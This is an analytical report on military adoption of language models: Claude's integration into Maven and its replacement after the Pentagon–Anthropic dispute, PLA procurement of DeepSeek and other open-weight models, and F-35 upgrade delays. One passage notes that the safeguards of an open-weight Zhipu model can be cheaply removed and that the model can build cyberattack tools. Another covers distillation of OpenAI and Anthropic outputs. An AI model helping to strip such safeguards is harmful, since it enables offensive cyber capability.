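In late 2026 the AI pilots for the Gripen and the F-16 were still in testing, but the United States had already used an AI upgrade to its command networks in a war. Palantir had added Anthropic's language model Claude to its Maven targeting software in late 2024. Adding the model was quick, but it depended on seven years of work on data, networks and image recognition. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and Palantir replaced the model in Maven within a few months.

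### From an image to an approved target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Its best-known product, Maven Smart System, shows the battlefield on a single map that staff can use to find targets and order strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, explains how the system works.

The system first gathers data, which in 2024 came from 179 sources for the version at Central Command, the command that runs US operations in the Middle East. Machine vision models then search satellite images and drone video and label each possible target with a yellow box, and an analyst checks the label. Without these models, much of the imagery would go unseen. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its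 satellites.

The language model works with text and with labels from machine vision. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also suggest courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

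Another algorithm compares distance, fuel and time to strike, then suggests which aircraft or missile should attack. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Before a commander approves it, US doctrine calls for staff to positively identify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against military necessity and obtain a legal review, as Kane and Chaudhry explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

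### Seven years of groundwork

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data, took over as the main contractor. Many military sensors produced data in incompatible formats, so analysts had to consult several separate systems. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that before the project's tools were introduced, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

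Maven saved a great deal of labour before Claude was added to it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many people consider the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. Exercises are easier than wars, but even a tenth of that saving would be impressive.

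Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to an outside company's language model, and Palantir showed a mock-up of its military use in 2023. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks through this platform. Klare dates Claude's merger with Maven to late 2024, within two months of the announcement, so the technical work presumably started earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on them.

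Adding Claude to Maven was clearly an upgrade, but Maven itself is harder to classify because it draws on drones and satellites the military already had, yet also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Another military would need something like Maven to supply a language model with data before it could get the same benefit from buying one.

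### Targets processed and targets struck

The figures Steckler cites for Maven's speed come from an unnamed NGA official quoted in the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. The table compares these figures with the pace of the war in Iran.

| | Targets per day | Days needed for 13,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Processing before machine vision | Fewer than 100 | More than 130 |
| Processing with machine vision | 1,000 | 13 |
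| Processing with machine vision and Claude | 5,000 | 2.6 |
| Actual strikes on Iran | 342 | 38 |

The war began on 28 February 2026. According to a White House count that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. They hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours and averaged about 324 a day after that. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

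US forces therefore struck about 7 percent as many targets a day as they could reportedly process. Machine vision without Claude would have been enough to process nearly three times as many targets as they struck on an average day. The campaign was probably limited instead by the supply of weapons and of aircraft and ships to launch them, or by the number of targets worth attacking. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, pointed to supply when he asked whether its logistics could support strikes at this pace for months or years (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

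Reviewers' time may be another limit. If each target took ten minutes of human review, 342 targets would need about seven people working an eight-hour shift, and 5,000 would need more than 100. At 20 seconds each, four people could review 5,000. According to Kane and Chaudhry, reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person flagged by Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, although the Israeli military disputes parts of that account. A high processing rate can therefore mean that a force has many reviewers or that it reviews each target very briefly.

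The gap between 5,000 and 342 doesn't show how much of Maven's capacity went unused, because nobody has published a definition of a processed target. Staff may reject many processed targets, or process a moving target several times. The 5,000 could also be a peak from a test. Faster processing can help even without raising the daily total, because a mobile missile launcher may drive away if processing takes an extra hour.

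The starting figure of fewer than 100 is also doubtful. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo of the first day in Iran was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they mean targets, the military was probably striking several hundred a day in 2003, long before Maven existed. The official's figure may cover only a single targeting cell, or only targets that analysts find during a campaign, not those listed beforehand. CSIS's statement that the first day's strikes were ten times what was possible before Maven therefore looks too strong.

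Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The pace of bombing also varies widely for other reasons. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, notes that the US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000 targets, but reported dropping 500 munitions in one day at the height of the war.

### Accuracy and civilian harm

A count of processed targets does not show how many were identified correctly. In the 18th Airborne Corps' evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Analysts check Maven's labels, which should keep many of its mistakes off target lists, but faster processing gives them more mistakes to catch.

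The image models may well have improved since 2024, but Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside or outside the programme knows how many identifications were right during the Iran campaign. They also worry that the language model can present an invented detail as fluently as a true one, with precise coordinates.

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Klare reports over 170 dead, most of them children, while Kane and Chaudhry report 156. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not record the change. According to Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment, the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that people had made the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

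Both accounts may be right. Software that relies on an outdated map will repeat the map's errors, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to notice them. Kane and Chaudhry also blame disconnected databases, a problem that Maven is supposed to reduce. The evidence doesn't show whether a slower process would have saved the school.

Steckler suggests that the number of targets is a poor measure of strategic success, as was the number of American attack sorties in Vietnam, which reached the hundreds of thousands.

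### Spread to other commands and allies

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved programme in its budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system.

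Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that the department was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. He linked the recent growth to the war in Iran, but the percentage growth was higher before the war. The number of users grew by about 150% in the eight months to January and about 100% in the next eight. These totals don't show how many people use the language model, or how often.

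A shortage of computing power could slow the spread of the language model. A drone's homing software runs on the drone's own processor, but a language model used by 100,000 people runs on shared servers, which must be secure for classified work. Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges and said the department wanted Congress to fund government-owned data centres.

CSIS reports that NATO allies already use Maven. NATO itself has bought the system, according to AI Directory's summary of a report by The Verge. An ally that buys Maven may not receive the same language model, because few models are available on classified networks.

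Other countries use different Palantir products. The Insider's *General AI* reports that the British and Israeli armed forces use the company's software and that Japan, Norway and Denmark have tested it. Ukraine uses Palantir software to analyse intelligence and plan long-range strikes. All of these forces got the software from Palantir, so its spread doesn't show that Maven is easy to copy. Ukraine also has its own battlefield network, Delta, and Palantir's chief executive has praised Ukrainian targeting software as among the most advanced in the world. But Delta took years to build too. Ukraine began developing it in 2016, a year before Project Maven started.

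### The dispute over Claude

Claude is a hosted model, which customers use under licence without getting their own copy as they would with an open-weight model. Its supplier can set conditions on its use, decline to renew a contract or withhold new versions.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

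The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either of the prohibited purposes, but that suppliers had to allow all lawful uses. It threatened to cancel a contract worth up to $200 million, use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to cooperate, and label the company a supply chain risk (Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026)). The last two threats were in tension, because compelling the company to cooperate would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the label implied that Claude was dangerous to have.

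Each side thought the other wanted too much control. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Kane and Chaudhry are uneasy about private companies making such policy decisions, but they also think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use.

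Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump told government agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The war with Iran began a day later, and the military still used Anthropic's model in the opening weeks. Amodei said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat. Neither side therefore tested the effects of a sudden cut-off.

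The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions, which rested on two different laws. In the summer a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Such a limit would give the supplier more control than a contract term, which a customer can break, because the customer cannot easily remove a refusal trained into the model.

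Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself put Claude back into Maven.

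### How quickly Palantir replaced the model

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, Scientific American reports. By 1 May the Pentagon had authorised eight AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks, up from one.

Installing a replacement took longer than signing a contract. In mid-March Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir therefore probably made the switch between mid-April and early July, at most about four months after the Pentagon's formal decision on 3 March.

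Other systems took longer. The Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days of 6 March, a deadline of 2 September, but on 10 September Michael said that only about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools.

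The military seems to have lost little by the change. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reasons to play down any loss. The strike figures can't show whether the military lost anything, because the switch came after the 38 days they cover.

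Anthropic could not keep the military from getting a language model by refusing the Pentagon's terms, because its competitors were willing to supply one. Refusal would have had more effect if all the leading companies had insisted on the same limits. OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance to its own agreement after criticism, according to Scientific American. In June, however, a presidential memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology.

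Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was, because its software combines the military's data and lets customers exchange one language model for another. The US government could at least threaten Palantir with the measures it used against Anthropic. Allies that have bought Maven have much less leverage over an American company and also depend on continued permission from the US government.

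## Open-weight language models in the Chinese military

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the military used Claude under licence. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek cannot control the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) use of its models in this way, because it publishes their weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek's best-known models came out in December 2024 and January 2025, and by February 2025 they had appeared in a military tender and on a new military vehicle. The evidence that PLA units use them in operations is much weaker.

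### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a user has copied an open-weight model's files onto a server, the model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't cut off access by closing an account. If the server isn't connected to the internet, the developer can't tell that anyone is using the model.

Deleting the original files would not help either, because other people have already copied and changed them. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone.

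Users can remove the refusals built into an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee says a user can strip the safeguards from the newest model of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. According to an American AI company, that model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier because of its hacking ability.

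The PLA has avoided relying on a single developer. In May 2026 it asked for a system that would run four families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models) on an internal network with no internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). If one company stopped publishing weights, the PLA's copy of its model would lose value as rivals improved, but the PLA could turn to the other three.

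The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military (Taipei Times, 2025). That may be true, but the military could run DeepSeek's models without the company's help.

Suppliers have only partial control even over hosted models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have trained their own models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. This technique, distillation, produces a small model that can run locally. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review found it in wide use across more than 80 papers and patents. OpenAI or Anthropic could close the researchers' accounts, but the researchers would keep the outputs they had collected and the models they had trained.

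### From Llama to DeepSeek

Chinese military suppliers were using open models well before DeepSeek became famous. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes several examples. In October 2023, the defence contractor DataExa said the platform behind its "Tianji military large model" included Meta's Llama, BLOOM from the international BigScience project, and ChatGLM from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

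In June 2024 researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Llama 13B, a fairly small model, to analyse open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and social media. They claimed that the result could support strategic planning and commanders' decisions. They also warned that existing language models produced too much fabricated information to be suitable for this work without adaptation. Later that year the military's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on using language models to process satellite imagery. The application repeatedly cited two versions of Llama.

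DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model, which reasons through a problem before answering, in January 2025. Haver found the first military procurement document naming DeepSeek in February. By late May, such documents contained over 150 references to the company, although that figure counts some documents more than once.

The interval looks very different if it starts with the first open model in each family.

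| Model | First open release | First known product or patent | First known tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM and its successors | March 2023 | October 2023 (7 months) | October 2024 (19 months) |
| Qwen | August 2023 | September 2024 (13 months) | May 2025 (21 months) |
| DeepSeek, all models | November 2023 | April 2024 (5 months) | February 2025 (15 months) |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 only | December 2024 and January 2025 | February 2025 (1–2 months) | February 2025 (1–2 months) |

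These intervals are upper limits, since there may be earlier tenders that nobody has described publicly. They suggest that PLA buyers can react within weeks to a model they want, but showed little interest in DeepSeek until it had a model good enough to attract attention.

TRS, a Chinese supplier of intelligence software, says in its annual report that it began building on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, months before R1's release. By 11 March 2025, about seven weeks after that release, it had added R1 to the same product line, launched in June 2023. As with Palantir's replacement of Claude, adding a new model to working software took far less time than building the software.

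### Four grades of evidence

Many accounts of the PLA's use of AI mix together papers, purchases and demonstrations, which support very different conclusions.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | The Llama 13B intelligence model | Military researchers were working on the idea |
| Tender | A cyber training range that must work with DeepSeek | Part of the PLA wanted to buy it |
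| Displayed product | Norinco's P60 vehicle | A supplier had something to show |
| Confirmed use by a unit | Reported pilots, but no identified live operation | Soldiers had the capability |

The tenders cover a wide range of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third was for the model's use in "psychological attack" and propaganda. IANS reports two requests for more ordinary work, one from October 2024 for Zhipu's models on a military office network and another for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

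Researchers disagree about how many tenders name DeepSeek. Reuters, in an investigation carried by the Taipei Times, found a dozen in 2025, and only one that named Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens naming DeepSeek in six months. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld. Even the larger count is small for a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, since a hundred notices in six months would be about one in 45,000.

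The same purchase can also appear in two notices. McFaul and Bresnick date the request for the cyber range to March 2025 and place the unit in Anhui Province, while IANS describes a notice of 10 July. Both notices specify "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may be two stages of one project.

A tender doesn't show that the requested system worked. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some projects to fail. If the first DeepSeek tender followed that schedule, its supplier would have delivered between May and August 2025. But the public notices leave out classified purchases, so they could understate what the PLA has.

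The best-known product shown publicly is the P60, a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. According to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), it runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 km/h. Norinco can't have designed a vehicle around DeepSeek's V3 or R1 in two months, so it must have added the model to an existing design. Driving at that speed depends on fast perception and steering software, and large language models are poorly suited to that job. DeepSeek more plausibly handles instructions or planning. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle as a sign of China's progress, which gave Norinco a reason to associate it with a fashionable name.

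The evidence of actual use comes mostly from suppliers and engineers. TRS lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities among the customers for its intelligence model, but Haver points out that a company has an incentive to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects are under way. They also cite a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which designs Chinese fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. He is a credible source on his own team's work, but his statement doesn't show that combat units use the model.

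The congressional investigators didn't identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported with "moderate confidence" a channel between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence bureau, based on several visits to the company's headquarters by people associated with the bureau, most recently in August 2026. They didn't say what the visitors discussed. On the public evidence, the PLA has very probably bought systems containing these models, and some of its staff probably use them, but nobody outside China can say how many systems there are or how well they work.

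### The hardware a free model needs

Downloading R1 costs nothing, but running it requires a lot of memory. It has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes if each takes one byte. Nvidia's H100, a processor for data centres, holds 80 gigabytes, so a unit would need at least nine H100s to load a single copy, not counting memory for the text the model is working on. Even the largest Jetson Orin, the type of computer in Russia's V2U drone, has only 64 gigabytes.

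Smaller models are easier to run. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. At two bytes per parameter, the two models would need about 204 gigabytes of memory and fit on three of the chips. The laboratory probably wanted the rest to retrain the models or to run many jobs at once. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If so, the laboratory was relying on an American model as well as American chips.

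The H100 is under US export controls, and the request doesn't show that the laboratory received any of the chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Many other notices require Chinese technology. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose servers mainly use Huawei processors. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek for running on these less advanced chips.

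This makes some purchases hard to classify. Putting a model on an office network that already has powerful servers is a software upgrade. In January 2026, however, the PLA asked for new servers that could support work with Qwen and DeepSeek for an "intelligent command information system". The models and perhaps the command software were already available, but the PLA still had to buy the servers.

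### Secret data and trained staff

A general-purpose model contains little information about an enemy's radar or the PLA's own procedures. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote in 2023 that they had too little specialised text to train models for defence technology intelligence, partly because much of it is secret.

A patent application from a Norinco research institute describes a way to adapt a military model based on ChatGLM to a narrower task. The institute collects five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. It turns these into nine datasets and uses them to prepare example instructions and answers. Military specialists check and correct the examples, and the institute then continues the model's training on them, a step called fine-tuning.

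The patent calls for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model. In one common version, the developer leaves a large table of weights W as it is and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B can have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A can have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the correction requires only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. An institute that could never train a large model from scratch can therefore still adapt one.

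Fine-tuning doesn't keep a model up to date. PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned in August 2024 that a language model can only draw on its training data, so it can't replace current intelligence. The Norinco design therefore adds a database that staff update in real time. The software looks up relevant entries and gives them to the model along with the user's question. This will work only if units keep sending accurate reports in formats the software can read.

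Private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, and Cheung and Lau suggest that they may respond to the market faster than state-owned firms. But they are not always reliable. In February 2026 a notice on the PLA's procurement platform banned 100 Trust from military contracts for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

The PLA also needs people who can tell when the model is wrong. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA wants AI decision support partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Those officers would have to judge the model's advice, and the weakest of them are likely to miss the most errors.

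### What Chinese military researchers doubt

Chinese military authors discuss these problems openly. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in February 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic consequences in command and control. Others worry that foreign intelligence services will use AI to flood the internet with convincing falsehoods, which a model trained on public sources would then reproduce in its answers to Chinese analysts. Haver adds that a model built to conform to Party ideology may give commanders analysis that reflects what the Party already believes, a risk that PLA authors would find harder to raise.

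Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy say that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. Chinese researchers cited by Cheung and Lau also found that DeepSeek's V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes reported that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests used too few examples to be statistically convincing. Some authors fear that open components could expose code or leak data. Supporters of wide deployment respond by proposing more verification, watermarks that trace a model's output, and stricter access controls.

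Some of this literature is unreliable. The paper that considers R1 too large recommends V3 as a more compact alternative, but DeepSeek published both with 671 billion parameters. The paper may mean one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Another paper says that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and a model that needs nine data-centre processors won't fit on a small drone anyway. Claims like these are a reason to discount the more ambitious plans, such as using DeepSeek throughout the PLA's command and surveillance network.

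The more modest uses are easier to believe. A model that translates foreign news or drafts reports can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because an analyst has time to check the results. An existing office can also adopt it without new units or doctrine.

### Russia as a second adopter

Russian developers also adapt Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's models instead of training large models of their own, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study of Russian drones. Because the models can be downloaded without a sale, Russia can use American and French work despite sanctions. This finding doesn't show that Russian units use the models in combat.

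Russia is more exposed than China to a change of policy by the models' developers. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Russian developers would keep the models they had already downloaded but might need Beijing's permission to get newer ones.

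## The F-35 upgrade that waited for new hardware

The PLA could download DeepSeek's models for free but still had to buy servers to run them. The F-35, an American stealth fighter built by Lockheed Martin, faced the same kind of hardware limit on a far larger scale. Its modernisation programme, Block 4, relies heavily on software. By June 2026 the US government had accepted more than 1,300 of the jets for itself and 19 other countries, according to the programme chief's Senate testimony, *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello* (Masiello, 2026). Yet the Pentagon doesn't expect to finish even a reduced Block 4 before 2031, 13 years after it set out the original plan.

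Block 4 consists largely of new weapons, better radar, electronic warfare, communications and navigation, rather than AI. The case therefore shows how hard it can be to upgrade a complex aircraft, whatever the new software does.

### Why the software needed new computers

Block 4 depends on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of new electronics. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the annual assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, lists TR-3's main parts as a new mission computer, memory system and cockpit display. These replace an older set called TR-2. TR-3 also includes new sensors that give the pilot a view all around the aircraft and detect incoming missiles.

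Many Block 4 functions need more processing power and memory than the older TR-2 computers have, so finishing their code early would not have helped. Lockheed also had to get the F-35's existing functions working on the new TR-3 computers before it could add anything, and even that proved very difficult. Test pilots found that the TR-3 software didn't start reliably and had problems with the radar and cockpit displays in flight.

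Some of Block 4 went ahead on the old computers. Masiello told senators that the programme had fielded 22 of the original capabilities, seven of them in the previous year's software upgrade (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*, 2026, transcript). The other 15 must have reached the US fleet when it had no combat-capable TR-3 jets, so they ran on TR-2.

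### How far the programme has slipped

The best public account of the delays is *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The table combines the audit's figures with Masiello's count of capabilities, the original TR-3 date from Defense One (2025), and the original TR-3 price from The Edge Singapore.

| | Original plan | Latest public figure |
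|---|---|---|
| First combat-capable TR-3 jets | April 2023 | 2026 |
| Block 4 complete | 2026 | 2031 at the earliest |
| Capabilities in Block 4 | 66 | 55 |
| Cost of Block 4 | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Cost of TR-3 | $712 million | $1.9 billion |

The $16.5 billion estimate dates from 2021 and covers a larger package, not the reduced one. The 55 capabilities include some that the Pentagon added after 2018. It has postponed others, including those that need a better engine, and dropped some that the armed forces no longer want. A review team commissioned by the Pentagon concluded in 2024 that many of the planned capabilities wouldn't reach the fleet until the mid-2030s.

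Lockheed kept building jets while TR-3 was unfinished. The US armed forces refused to accept them without working TR-3 equipment, so deliveries stopped for a year and Lockheed parked the new aircraft at its own sites. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting jets that could be used for training but not combat. By May 2025 it had taken 174 of them and was withholding about $5 million of Lockheed's payment for each, or $870 million in all.

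These jets flew with a "truncated" version of the software. To make it more stable, the programme had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had, so the new jets were at first less capable than the old ones. By the end of September 2025 the US armed forces had received 158 TR-3 jets, about a fifth of their 812 F-35s, and DOT&E reported that none was combat-capable.

The figures for 2026 are patchier. Masiello said in June that TR-3 was "not a degrader" and that the jets were mission capable, but a jet only has to be able to perform one of its assigned missions to count as mission capable. He also said the previous year's upgrade included seven Block 4 capabilities, and he expected another six that summer. The claim of seven appears to contradict DOT&E, which found that the programme fielded no new combat capability in the 2025 fiscal year. Both could be right if the upgrade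 reached squadrons after the fiscal year ended on 30 September.

GAO completed its 2026 assessment of F-35 modernisation in June, but the Pentagon blocked its public release, the first time it had done so in more than 20 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Four congressional committees received the assessment. The Pentagon has also ended its public weapons testing reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Without these reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell which F-35s have received which upgrades.

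### How much of the delay was due to hardware?

Hardware caused the first part of the delay. The supplier of the mission computer began production with an immature design, then delivered too few units, late and with defects. By July 2025 the programme office considered that problem solved, but the new sensor suite was still unfinished and the software unstable.

Software for the old computers was also late, so the new hardware can't fully explain the delays. Two earlier versions, 30R06 and 30R07, each took 13 months from first test flight to release. The next, 30R08, had taken more than 45 months by the end of September 2025 and still wasn't in service. The programme had planned three iterations of it but needed at least 13. During that fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

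The two problems made each other worse. The programme had converted most of its development test aircraft to TR-3, which left fewer for testing TR-2 software, and its engineers had to maintain two versions of the code. In his written statement, Masiello blamed a cycle in which "software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity". This is the integration problem that Gilli and Gilli describe. Saab worked much faster on the Gripen E, whose computers could already run the new agent.

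Cooling also limits upgrades, because electronics produce heat. The complete Block 4 would use all 32 kilowatts of cooling available on the jet, and Masiello said later upgrades require 62 to 80 kilowatts. An improved engine, due in 2031, will help only slightly, and a new cooling system will follow a few years later. If a future AI program needs a more powerful processor, that processor would have to share the available cooling with the radar and other equipment.

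Older jets must also go into a depot to receive TR-3. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reports that in 2026 a US Navy depot completed its first conversions of F-35Bs, the version that can land vertically. The United States had 654 jets without TR-3 in September 2025. If it converted none of them and received 85 new jets a year, the number the Pentagon requested for 2027, TR-3 jets wouldn't outnumber the older ones until about mid-2031.

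The Block 4 upgrade will take at least 13 years, compared with about 15 for the original F-35. The Pentagon set the aircraft's first cost baseline in 2001, and the Marine Corps had declared its first jets ready for operations by 2016. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the upgrade, because squadrons can use each new capability as it arrives, but it still counts against the idea that upgrading is much faster than developing a new aircraft.

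### An AI function for identifying targets

Lockheed has tested at least one AI function on the F-35. In a project called Overwatch, it flew a jet from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with a model that helps identify the sources of radar and other electronic signals. The model produced its own identification, which appeared on the pilot's display. According to Lockheed, engineers could label an unfamiliar signal after a flight, retrain the model within minutes and load the new version for the next flight.

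That turnaround is impressive beside the 45 months for 30R08, but the two figures measure different things. Retraining a model that is already on a test jet skips most of the work of getting it into the fleet. A version for squadrons would have to run alongside the F-35's other software without breaking it, which is where ordinary updates have been held up. If Lockheed can get the model through that process once, later retraining could be much quicker, unless the Pentagon requires a full set of tests each time.

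The model also needs examples of enemy signals, which armed forces collect and keep secret. If a customer received the software without new data, its classifier would slowly go out of date, much like the Ukrainian models trained on old roadside footage.

### What the United States controls after delivery

A country that buys the F-35 continues to depend on the United States for as long as it flies the jet.

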